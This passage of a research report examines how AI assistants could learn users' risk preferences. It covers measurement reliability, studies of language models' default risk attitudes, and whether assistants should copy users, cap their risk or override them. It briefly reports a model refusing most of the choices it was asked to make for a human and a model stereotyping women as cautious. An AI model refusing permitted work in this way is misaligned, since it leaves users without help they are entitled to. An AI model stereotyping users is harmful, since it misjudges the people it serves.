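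| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Stated propensity | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, so about three quarters of the variation in a typical behavioural measure is noise. Choices from a menu of lotteries are a behavioural measure. The evidence on such measures is relatively thin, since only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations came from them.

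The correlation between a first and a later test fell substantially as the time between them grew. It fell more for the two kinds of self-report than for behavioural measures, which had a lower correlation to begin with. Stated propensity was most stable in middle age. Reliability also varied by topic, especially for reported frequency, where it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Behavioural measures were slightly more reliable for investment (0.33) than for insurance (0.21).

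People are more consistent within a single session. Holt and Laury had participants complete their low-stakes price list twice, with high-stakes lists in between. Almost half made the same number of safe choices both times, and very few changed by more than one. But one extra safe choice lowers the implied α by nearly 0.3, so even small changes matter when an assistant needs a numerical estimate of α.

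### Agreement between measures

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures. The correlation was about 0.1 or less between measures of different types, such as a person's stated tendency to take risks and a lottery task.

Most of the studies behind these averages used only a few measures. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to the same 1,507 adults, aged 20 to 36, in day-long sessions. The behavioural tasks included choosing between lotteries, turning over cards and inflating a simulated balloon. Results on these tasks correlated on average at only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the measures of stated propensity, which correlated at 0.20 with each other.

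Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone on each measure, from the boldest to the most cautious, and averaged each person's ranks. These averages would run from near 1 to near 1,507 if the measures agreed perfectly, but most would fall near the middle if the measures were unrelated. The averages for the behavioural tasks looked almost exactly like those from random rankings. Someone who was among the boldest in the balloon task could be nearly anywhere in the ranking for lotteries.

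The self-reports were more coherent. Frey and colleagues used a method from research on intelligence to look for a general factor that would account for what the measures had in common. They found one, which they call R, in the propensity and frequency measures. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between two tests six months apart in a group of 109 people. The averages for single measures were 0.68 for propensity, 0.65 for frequency and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. But R accounts for only about 19 percent of the total variation, because the statistical model explained 31 percent of the total and R made up 61 percent of that.

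R explained little or nothing about the behavioural tasks. A separate factor covered choices among lotteries, which suggests that lottery tasks share something other than what people report about their own risk-taking. Part of the disagreement may arise because some tasks also require learning from experience and others require arithmetic, and because the options shown can change the choice, as earlier sections showed.

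### Real and hypothetical stakes

People's answers to hypothetical questions about large sums can also differ from what they do when the money is real. Holt and Laury multiplied all the payoffs on their price list by 20, 50 or 90. Many participants completed the high-stakes list twice, first hypothetically and then for real money. These are the average numbers of safe choices out of ten, where a risk-neutral person would make four:

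| Payoffs multiplied by | People | Low stakes, real | High stakes, hypothetical | High stakes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising the hypothetical payoffs made almost no difference, while raising the real ones made people much more cautious. Of the 93 people in the first row, 44 were more cautious with real money than with hypothetical money, 42 didn't change and 7 were less cautious. At the highest stakes, the riskier lottery paid $346.50 or $9, and a third of the participants refused it whenever there was any chance of getting the $9.

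The gap in α is large. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $31 to $44 to someone who makes five safe choices, but less than $12 to someone who makes seven. An assistant that relied on hypothetical answers at the highest stakes would therefore take risks that many of these people would refuse.

Holt and Laury wrote in 2005 that, with few exceptions, participants saw the low stakes first, then the hypothetical high stakes and then the real ones. The hypothetical list could have influenced the real choices that followed. However, at 20 times the original payoffs, another 57 people saw only the real list and another 25 saw only the hypothetical one. The published averages imply that these groups made about 6.3 and 5.3 safe choices, the same difference of one. An order effect on the increase in safe choices from low to high stakes is harder to rule out, because everyone started with the low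 stakes.

If caution does rise with the stakes, an α learned from cheap tickets won't hold for expensive ones, even when every choice is real.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hypothetical lottery questions to learn a user's risk preferences. They cite the gap between hypothetical and real choices, along with evidence that people appear more or less cautious depending on whether they are buying or selling a lottery, and that the ranking of people by caution changes with the method used to measure it. They add that an assistant's questions could be even less valid than laboratory ones, because experimenters usually pay out one of the choices and an assistant presumably wouldn't. For developers who still want to learn from choices, they recommend asking questions that resemble real decisions in the assistant's own domain, and sorting users into broad categories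 instead of estimating precise parameters.

### How much of the disagreement is random error?

One reply to this verdict is that noisy measures will disagree even if they measure the same thing. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is half the true one. With the average reliabilities from Bagaïni and colleagues, a propensity question and a behavioural task could correlate at no more than √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, even if they measured exactly the same preference. Correcting for unreliability would raise their observed correlation from about 0.1 to 0.26, which is still low, but it would raise the correlation between two behavioural measures from 0.20 to 0.80.

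The same calculation with Frey and colleagues' averages raises the correlation between behavioural tasks only from 0.08 to 0.17. The two results may differ because most behavioural measures in the review were about investment, gambling or insurance, while Frey and colleagues used a more varied set of games. This correction is crude because it uses averages, but the results suggest that similar tasks may be noisy measures of one preference and that very different tasks are not.

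Measurement error can make a person's risk preferences look less consistent across choices than they are. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) introduces a technique that corrects for this error by measuring the same thing twice. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, whatever the measurements share must come from the person, so each can be used to correct the other. In a student sample, the correction raised the correlations between four measures of risk preference from a range of 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

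In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (2023), Bokern, Linde and colleagues applied the technique to 4,282 Dutch workers, about a third of them self-employed. Participants completed three types of price list and a task in which they divided money between a guaranteed early payment and a later, often uncertain one. One in five received real money for one of their choices. Participants also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, in general and in financial, career and health matters. The paper cites a 2017 study by Andreas Pedroni and others among those in which different paid methods gave different patterns of risk preference.

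| Comparison | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One price list with another | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Price lists with the division task | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| One stated rating with another | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Paid tasks with stated ratings | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

The correction removes most of the disagreement between the price lists, which came mainly from random error. It raises the agreement between paid tasks and stated ratings much less. Even a correlation of 0.39 means that one measure accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in the other. Frey and colleagues also found that the gap between self-reports and behavioural tasks remained after correction, although some of their tasks were too unreliable to correct safely. In the review by Bagaïni and colleagues, whether two measures were of the same type and about the same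 subject explained nearly 19 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed, while differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent.

The technique assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, so if a user habitually picks the middle option in both, the correction treats that habit as part of her preference. It also estimates only how strongly two preferences are related across a population. To learn one user's preference, an assistant needs more choices from that user. If a measure has a reliability of 0.25, averaging 12 independent repetitions raises it to 0.80.

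### Predicting behaviour outside the test

Bokern and colleagues compared their measures with government records of participants' savings, investments, debts and self-employment, and with participants' own reports of social distancing and handwashing during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Each stated rating was significantly related to at least six of the seven outcomes, and each paid task to at most three. Overall, 30 percent of people had investments, and those whose stated willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to have them. For the paid tasks, the difference was 1 or 2 points and not significant. Correcting for error strengthened the relationships that were already clear but revealed no new ones.

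Lottery tasks are hardest to defend on this point, because an assistant needs to predict what its user wants in real decisions. The tasks might have done badly because they were confusing, so Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who had shown the best understanding. Three of the four paid tasks then predicted who had investments, with differences of 5 to 10 points, but the financial rating still did better, with a difference of 13. Predictions of the other outcomes improved little. The possible winnings, at most €186, may also have been too small to reveal how people handle their savings.

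The general question, which asks how willing someone is to take risks overall, also predicted behavior fairly well. People who rated themselves one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to have investments and 8 percentage points more likely to be self-employed. Questions about specific areas predicted behavior in those areas better. Thomas Dohmen and others had found something similar in Germany, where people who were one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks had a 34 percent higher rate of investing in stocks.

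Smaller studies have been less encouraging. Bokern and colleagues describe a British sample of 661 people in which no method, including the general question, was significantly related to more than two of eight reported behaviours. In a Dutch sample of 1,122, no method was significantly related to any of the six reported behaviours. Small samples can easily miss weak relationships, but they should have detected a strong one.

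It is also unclear what the general question measures. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) used several samples from a collection of about 13,000 participants and found that answers to the question were only weakly correlated with paid lottery valuations, even after correction for error. In a representative US sample, the answers were more closely related to how much people gave away, trusted others and punished unfairness in paid games than to how they valued lotteries. Random error made up only 18 percent of the variation in the answers, compared with 25 percent for the valuations. The question therefore measures something consistently, but mostly not what the lotteries measure. Part of what it measures may be how people habitually use the answer scale, since those with lower cognitive test scores were more likely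 to choose 0, 5 or 10.

Chapman and colleagues judge measures of risk preference against paid choices, while Bokern and colleagues also judge them against behaviour outside the experiment. Both can be right, because two measures that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Suppose u, v and w are three uncorrelated traits that vary equally between people. If answers to the general question depend on u + v, lottery choices on v + w and investing on u − w, the question correlates at 0.5 with both lottery choices and investing, but those two correlate at −0.5 with each other. An assistant could therefore use the general question as a rough guide to who takes risks in daily life, and perhaps to sort users into broad classes, but it shouldn't convert the answer into an α.

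### From one domain to another

Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of someone who cuts it close at the airport but is very cautious with her retirement savings. They cite Dohmen and others' German survey, in which people's stated willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health, careers and finances correlated at about 0.5. A single component explained about 60 percent of the variation, which might seem to be further evidence of a general trait. In fact it follows almost entirely from the correlations. If k ratings all correlate at r, the largest component explains

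(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. With r = 0.5, that is 60 percent for five ratings and 58 percent for six.

Some of the gap between domains is again random error. In the Dutch data, correcting for this error raised the correlation between financial and health ratings from 0.46 to 0.70, and between career and health ratings from 0.35 to 0.56. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and others in which choices about money and about medical risks correlated at 0.48 to 0.54. When people repeated the same tasks, the correlations were similar, at 0.46 to 0.61, so the change of domain may have made little difference there. However, in the Dutch study, willingness to take health risks didn't predict who had investments, although it was the best predictor of ignoring advice on social distancing.

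When a travel assistant offers real itineraries, the objection about hypothetical stakes doesn't apply, because the user has to take the flight she picks. Her choices also involve the same kind of decision the assistant will make for her, as Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend. They are still noisy, and the menu still influences them. They are a much less certain guide to the risks she would accept with her savings or medical treatment, and Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against applying what an assistant learns in one domain to another.

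The correlations suggest a slightly more permissive rule. Return to the simplified population in which α averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each choice measures it with an error of 0.4. Suppose this holds for both travel and investing, and the assistant knows from many bookings that a user's α for travel is 0.2. Its best guess about her α for investing, before she has made any investment choices, depends on the correlation between the two:

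| True correlation between domains | Best guess for investing | Standard deviation | Worth how many investment choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 3.8 |

Even if the correlation is 0.7, everything the assistant has learned from her travel choices is no more informative about her investing than roughly four investment choices would be. The assistant can reasonably start with the travel estimate and let her investment choices soon outweigh it. But the figures of 0.5 and 0.7 come from what people say about themselves, and the correlation between their actual choices may be lower. A company whose assistant handles both travel and investments could measure that correlation among customers who use both services, provided that it varied the options they saw enough to keep the assistant's own guesses from skewing the data.

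## How well do language models infer and represent a user's risk preferences?

Developers of an assistant built on a language model could put the user's details or past choices into the prompt and let the model infer how much risk she would accept, instead of fitting a formula for α. For this to work well, the model has to predict what a person will choose, act on a risk preference once it has one, and ask questions that reveal the preference. Researchers have mostly tested these three abilities separately.

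### Predicting people's choices

The simplest thing to give a model is a description of the person. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini play the part of survey respondents: 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka and 145 people in Nanjing. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. The model then made the nine or ten lottery choices that the real person had faced, and Song and colleagues fitted the power formula to both sets of choices. Converted to the risk exponent α, the averages were:

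| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.58 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Hong Kong | 0.24 | −0.62 | 0.49 |
| Dhaka | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Nanjing | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The models were too cautious in every case except o1-mini in Hong Kong. The average person in Sydney would value a coin toss between $100 and $10 at about $45, while GPT-4o's version of that person would value it at about $25. The models were this cautious even though the prompts told them to focus on comparing expected values. Prompts in Chinese made the estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing less accurate for both models.

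Averages like these don't show whether a model can tell one person from another. The distribution of α among real people had a different shape in each city, sometimes with signs of two clusters, while the simulated distributions looked much alike. Song and colleagues ran each choice three times and kept the majority answer, which may explain some of this uniformity.

Personal details can also lead a model to stereotype people. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) asked two small models to classify 400 invented investors, half of them women. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, labelled 94.5 percent of the women and 24.5 percent of the men risk averse. Liu and colleagues note that other research also finds women more risk averse on average. That average doesn't justify treating nearly every woman as cautious. The labels didn't carry over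 to the model's choices. When it chose between lotteries and sure amounts on behalf of these investors, it was risk seeking for both men and women (α = 1.22 for each).

Past choices are better evidence about an individual, and Ellis and Huang's AI agent could predict most of a person's new choices from them.

No published study seems to have repeated the four-city comparison with the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who asked models to choose for a human by estimating that person's preferences. Someone with a typical laboratory α of 0.5 to 0.7 would value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 5.0 to 7.4 tokens. The most cautious models, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, valued it at about 8 tokens. No model with usable results fell within the typical range, even when each token was worth $10 to the human. Newer models may therefore assume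 that people are bolder than they are, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake. But the benchmark had no human participants, so it can't show how far off the models were.

### What a model chooses by default

When an instruction doesn't mention risk, the model has to settle the question somehow. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured these defaults by asking twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's choices with the formula

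V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent. A higher β means more caution. Every model was risk averse, but β ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

Suppose a client can have a 6 percent return with a standard deviation of 15, or a 10 percent return with a standard deviation of 30. The two portfolios tie at

β = (10 − 6) / (1,000 − 261) = 0.0054

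GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, would tend to choose the safer portfolio, while GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, would tend to choose the riskier one. The client could get a different portfolio just because the company running the assistant switched to a cheaper model.

These defaults also depend on presentation. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a compact table instead of sentences, β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk neutral. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two for every model. The average score corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds for Gemma 4 and a change of about 17 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster also swapped the order of the two portfolios for seven open models. The models picked the same position again, and therefore the other portfolio, in 14 percent of cases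 where one portfolio offered more return and the other less risk, and in 42 percent where the two were about equally good. They never did so when one portfolio was better in both respects.

The newest models are less sensitive to wording. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote their token gamble in dozens of ways, and GPT-5.6's valuation hardly changed. Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens even after they excluded the most extreme fifth of the results. They call Opus 5 the most stable of the models, but their figures measure spread, so it was the least stable. They suggest that models have become more stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly.

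That stability doesn't hold at larger stakes. In another test, a gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the gamble at 10 percent below its expected value at the lowest stakes and 24 percent below at the highest. In the power formula, α fell from about 0.25 to −0.9. The same model was risk neutral when the payoffs were tokens. GPT-5.6 was risk neutral at the lowest stakes and discounted the gamble by about 8 percent at the highest. The type of decision also matters. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to risk neutral in scenarios about medicine, farming and transport but were strongly risk averse when investing a teachers' pension fund.

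A model that only compares expected values may overlook the user's circumstances. It might, for example, book a risky connection for a traveller even if the prompt mentioned an important meeting. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models analyse the explanations that models gave for their choices. When models chose the option with the higher expected value, the share of explanations that didn't engage with the scenario at all rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

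### Acting on a given preference

Language models score as more risk-tolerant when told to be bold and less so when told to be cautious. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7, which counts as average. An aggressive prompt raised its score to 44.6, and a cautious one lowered it to 15.9. The other models' scores shifted in the same directions, though the shifts were smaller for models without instruction tuning.

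An assistant needs more precision than this, because "cautious" could describe an α of 0.5 or −1. Wang and colleagues therefore generated choices from specific utility formulas, including power formulas with α values of 0.29, 0 and 6, and tested whether the models could reproduce each formula's choices on new pairs of lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't improve accuracy.

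Training helped the models match choices generated by a formula. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the option the formula chose, while direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to make that option more likely relative to the rejected one. The models matched 85 to 98 percent of new choices after DPO and 58 to 97 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Even someone who knew the exact formula would have matched only 94 to 99.9 percent, because the target choices included random errors.

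Examples in the prompt failed, which is discouraging for assistants that rely on a user's booking history, but the failure may be specific to small models. Ellis and Huang's agent did learn something from people's choices, and Wang and colleagues set a different task, which was to imitate an artificial formula.

The trained preferences carried over to some new tasks. On menus of four lotteries, the DPO models matched 71 to 94 percent of the target choices, where guessing would give 25 percent. Wang and colleagues also used a questionnaire about risks in finance, health, recreation, ethics and social life. Training on lotteries changed the answers about finance most and the other answers relatively little. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on financial lotteries will show the same caution about medical treatment.

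Liu and colleagues tried training on statements instead of choices. They used DPO to make the model prefer statements that matched the label it had earlier given each invented investor, such as a liking for safe investments. They then tested it with new characters. For those described as cautious about both gains and losses, Llama's loss aversion coefficient rose from 0.32 to 0.55, so losses still counted for less than equal gains, and α barely changed, from 1.220 to 1.212. The model became slightly more cautious on these characters' behalf but was still risk-seeking.

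Buchanan and Foster came much closer to their targets by training Llama 3.1 8B directly on the strength of preference between portfolios. On new menus, the trained model had a β of 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They report that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but their standard errors imply that both fall just outside. The differences are too small to matter much in practice. Both targets were below the model's original β of 0.0091, so the experiment didn't test whether training could make it more cautious. The new menus also had the same format as the old ones. Since a compact table had been enough to make the untrained model almost risk neutral, the trained preferences need testing with other wordings.

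None of these experiments shows how precisely the leading models of late 2026 can follow a stated risk preference. Mikaelson and colleagues measured defaults without giving the models a preference to follow. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69 percent of the token choices it was asked to make for a human, while Opus 5 refused none.

### Asking the questions

Language models can phrase a question well, but they are not as good at keeping track of what they don't know or at working out which question would help most. Bayesian methods do both, but someone has to decide which features matter and turn the resulting comparisons into readable questions. In 2024, Kunal Handa and colleagues combined the two in a method called OPEN:

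1. The language model suggests features that might matter to the user.
2. A Bayesian program keeps a probability distribution over how much she cares about each feature and selects the comparison expected to reveal the most.
3. The language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question.
4. The program updates the distribution with her answer.

In their user studies, OPEN learned people's preferences better than existing methods that used only a language model or only Bayesian question selection.

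OPEN wasn't designed for risk preferences, but its division of work between a program and a language model could suit them. The program might select a choice between a slow, certain journey and one with a tight connection, and the model would then describe the two tickets. It could write that three in ten travellers miss the connection, or that seven in ten make it. These odds are the same, but users may adopt a different reference point for each wording and answer differently. Developers could reduce this problem by having the model always state probabilities and outcomes in the same way.

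In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues had language models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds, with three flights to choose from in each. Most of the models improved little after the first round, while a Bayesian program kept improving. Training the models to imitate the program's predictions helped, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. The flights differed in features such as price and duration but not in how uncertain the journey was, so the study didn't test learning about risk. Still, the results are a reason to have a separate program estimate α, as OPEN does for other preferences.

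If an assistant is trained on users simulated by a language model, that model also determines the simulated users' attitudes to risk. Training on users simulated by GPT-4o could lead the assistant to expect too much caution from real people, and training on users simulated by a risk-neutral model could lead it to expect too little.

### How the model's attitude reaches the user

Even if a separate program estimates α, a language model may still search for the options, cut them down to a shortlist and describe them. Its own attitude to risk can then influence what the user chooses. Stewart and colleagues' ten Warwick lotteries, which ran from a 50 percent chance of £50 to a 95 percent chance of £5, show how. A user with an α of 0.4 would like the 70 percent chance of £30 best. A risk-neutral model would shortlist the three lotteries with the highest expected values:

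- a 50 percent chance of £50
- a 55 percent chance of £45
- a 60 percent chance of £40

Her best choice from this shortlist is the 60 percent chance of £40. If the assistant treated that as a choice from all ten lotteries, it would put her α between 0.60 and 0.74. If it recorded the shortlist, it could conclude only that her α was below 0.74. A model with an α of 0.3 would have shortlisted the lotteries with a 70, 75 or 80 percent chance of winning, including her favourite. The same feedback problem arises when an assistant builds menus around a wrong estimate of the user, but here the assistant may have no estimate of her.

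The model's descriptions could also matter. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of nine chat models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts, and the bias towards gains disappeared or slightly reversed.

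The models' choices between gambles and sure amounts showed little of this bias. Most of them usually took the option with the higher expected value, and their loss aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with an average of about 2 in studies of people. A model could therefore describe an investment more enthusiastically than its choices suggest. Marks and Vollberg didn't ask the models to write descriptions for users, so this is untested. If it happens, having the model describe all the options together might help.

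No study seems to have measured how a model's attitude to risk affects a real user's choice through the shortlist and descriptions the model provides. In existing experiments, either models make the choices themselves or people choose from menus that researchers designed. A direct test would randomly assign users to one of two versions of the same model, trained to different levels of risk aversion, and have each version prepare shortlists from the same catalogue. Any systematic difference in how much risk the two groups took would come from the models. Buchanan and Foster have trained two such versions for choices between portfolios.

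## Should an assistant follow the learned preference, a stated one or a fixed risk class?

Even an accurate estimate of a user's risk preference doesn't settle how much risk an assistant should take for her. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude to risk, and the user picks from a few such tools, much as savers pick from Schwab's three portfolios. Developers can also combine the two designs by having the agent copy its user but ruling out extreme attitudes, by starting from a default that her behaviour can only partly shift, or by making an investment agent more careful than one that reserves restaurant tables.

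### The case for copying the user

Suppose a cautious investor learns that her adviser put her retirement savings into an extremely risky bet. The bet paid off, and she has slightly more money than she would have had from a safe investment. If she is cautious only as a way of ending up with money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about avoiding such risks, the bet was bad for her even though it paid off. Clatterbuck and colleagues link the first view of caution to tools and the second to proxy agents. But she could reasonably object on either view, because the adviser gambled with her savings without her consent.

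Copying a user's risk preferences matters most when an assistant acts in the user's name. A personal assistant who sends emails and arranges meetings for his employer misrepresents her if he takes risks she never would. Doctors and travel agents don't represent their clients in this way. A flight-booking assistant is therefore closer to a tool, although the traveller still bears the consequences of a risky booking, such as a tight connection.

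### The case for limits

Some users want risks that no responsible developer would help them take. An investment agent that copied an extreme risk seeker's preferences might put all her savings into lottery tickets. Human professionals already refuse extreme requests. A doctor doesn't have to order every test a very anxious patient wants, or perform any operation a bold one asks for.

Other people may also bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very cautious about being late. Her self-driving car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time, so it follows her preference and endangers everyone else on the road. They also suggest that large numbers of risk-seeking agents could drive up prices in a market, so that cautious people would have to take more risk to compete. This effect is speculative, but a developer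 could not prevent it by matching each user's risk preferences more accurately.

A third argument concerns responsibility. Copying a user's risk preference lets a developer say that the user wanted the risk, which may reduce the developer's legal liability but doesn't remove its moral responsibility. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators concluded that the probable cause was the supervising driver being distracted by her phone, and only she was charged. But Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. An assistant similarly shifts responsibility to a user when it asks her to approve a complicated booking moments before the fare expires. Her approval means little unless she has the time and information to refuse.

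### Should the default be cautious?

A developer who sets a fixed risk attitude has to choose it without knowing anything about the users. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken should get her passengers' permission before driving them, but she doesn't need permission to fix the belts first and arrive late.

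Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of unwanted risk and ignores the harm of missed gains. The objection has force on the menu from earlier sections, with A (a 0.1 chance of $100), B (an even chance of $10 or $1) and C (a sure $4). Each type of user loses this much, compared with her favourite option, if the assistant picks the default for her:

| Default | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1.0 |
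|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.95 | $2.43 | $0 |
| B | $0.16 | $0 | $4.50 |
| C | $0 | $0.58 | $6.00 |

Buchak's principle selects C, which has the largest loss in the table. If the three types are equally common, C is better than B only if a dollar lost by the most cautious type counts at least 13 times as much as a dollar lost by the others. That weight seems too high for small sums. It could be right for seat belts, where the worst outcome is death and caution causes a short delay.

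### What a user says, does and would endorse

Suppose a traveller tells her assistant that she is cautious, then picks the tight connection on five bookings in a row. Each time, that trip would take 8 hours if she made the connection and 20 if she missed it, with a 20 percent chance of missing it. The alternative would take 12 hours for certain. Her stated preference is for caution, but her revealed preference, the one that best explains her choices, looks bolder. She may also have what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a deep preference, the one that would best serve her underlying values and commitments.

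The learned and stated preferences may not conflict. The tight connection averages 10.4 hours, and the safe ticket takes 1.6 hours longer. A cautious traveller might accept one extra hour for certainty but not 1.6. The assistant can test this by offering a flight that is sure to take 11 hours. If she takes it, she is cautious, as she said, and her bookings are consistent with that. If she prefers the tight connection even to a sure 10 hours, she is accepting both a longer average journey and more uncertainty, and "cautious" is a poor description of how she chooses flights. She may have been thinking of her savings when she said it.

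If the conflict is real, the assistant needs to know whether she was describing herself or giving an instruction. If she said "I'm a cautious person," her five bookings are good evidence against that description, at least for flights. But if she said "Book me something safe, whatever I usually pick," her past choices are no reason to ignore the instruction, because they may be what she wants help with. A written profile containing only the word "cautious" could be either, so the assistant should ask which she meant.

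Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside because they are the hardest to elicit and a developer trying to serve them would have to impose standards it hadn't learned from the user. An assistant can get a little closer to them by asking when she isn't in the middle of booking and showing her what each policy leads to. For example, it could show her that over ten trips, she can expect the tight connection to save 4 hours on each of eight trips and add 8 hours on each of two, for a net saving of 16 hours. She would then know what she was agreeing to, though her answer would still be a stated preference that the question's wording could sway.

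### Correcting a mistake or overriding the user

The robo-adviser that averaged out an investor's random errors departed from her individual choices to follow her usual preference. When a choice rests on a mistaken belief, the assistant can correct the belief instead. If the traveller thinks she has a 5 percent chance of missing the connection and the true figure is 20 percent, the assistant can tell her so. If she then switches to the safe ticket, her earlier bookings were mistakes by her own standards. If she believes the figure and still wants the tight connection, booking the safe ticket would override her preference.

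People can also make choices one at a time that they would reject as a set. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept a hundred. Each toss gains $125 on average (Clatterbuck and colleagues mistakenly give $250), and the chance of being behind after a hundred tosses is only about 7 percent. An assistant that asked an investor to approve every trade separately could learn more caution than she would want for her whole portfolio.

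This doesn't mean the assistant should invest more boldly without asking her. In Schwab's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. But the aggressive portfolio had a much larger maximum loss, and nobody in 1970 knew how the period would end. An investor who chooses the conservative portfolio after seeing both the gains and the losses hasn't made an error the assistant needs to fix.

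Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an account of paternalism on which one person treats another paternalistically by interfering with her autonomy, without her consent, in the belief that this will benefit her. An assistant can therefore depart from a user's choices if she asked it to beforehand, or if she accepts the correction once she has seen the reason for it. Without her consent, it needs another justification, and protecting third parties is a much better one than a guess about her deeper values. Consent also has to be active, so leaving a preselected itinerary in place doesn't count.

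### One question and five classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a scheme that begins with what the user says and leaves learning until later:

1. Ask how willing she is to take risks, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing).
2. Use the answer to put her in one of five classes.
3. Match her with an agent designed for that class.
4. Have the agent choose among actions labelled with the corresponding level of risk.
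5. Let the agent adjust to her choices and feedback, but only within its own domain.

They illustrate the classes with arrival times for international flights:

| Answer | Class | Arrives before departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

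The labels in step 4 could come from experts or from data. One suggestion is for the most cautious agent to judge every option by the worst 5 percent of its outcomes. Given the two tickets from the start of the first section, it would compare 16 hours with 20 and book the long layover, although the averages are the same.

In step 5, an agent might notice that a cautious user keeps choosing slightly riskier flights and start offering her more of them. Her general risk class would stay the same, and the agent that handles her investments would learn nothing from her travel. If her behaviour differed greatly from her answer, the assistant could move her to another class. The traveller who calls herself cautious would begin with an agent that gets her to the airport four hours early, and her bookings would gradually outweigh that first answer. This order seems sensible, provided the assistant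 treats her statement as a description and not an instruction, because it needs the statement most when it has no choices to learn from.

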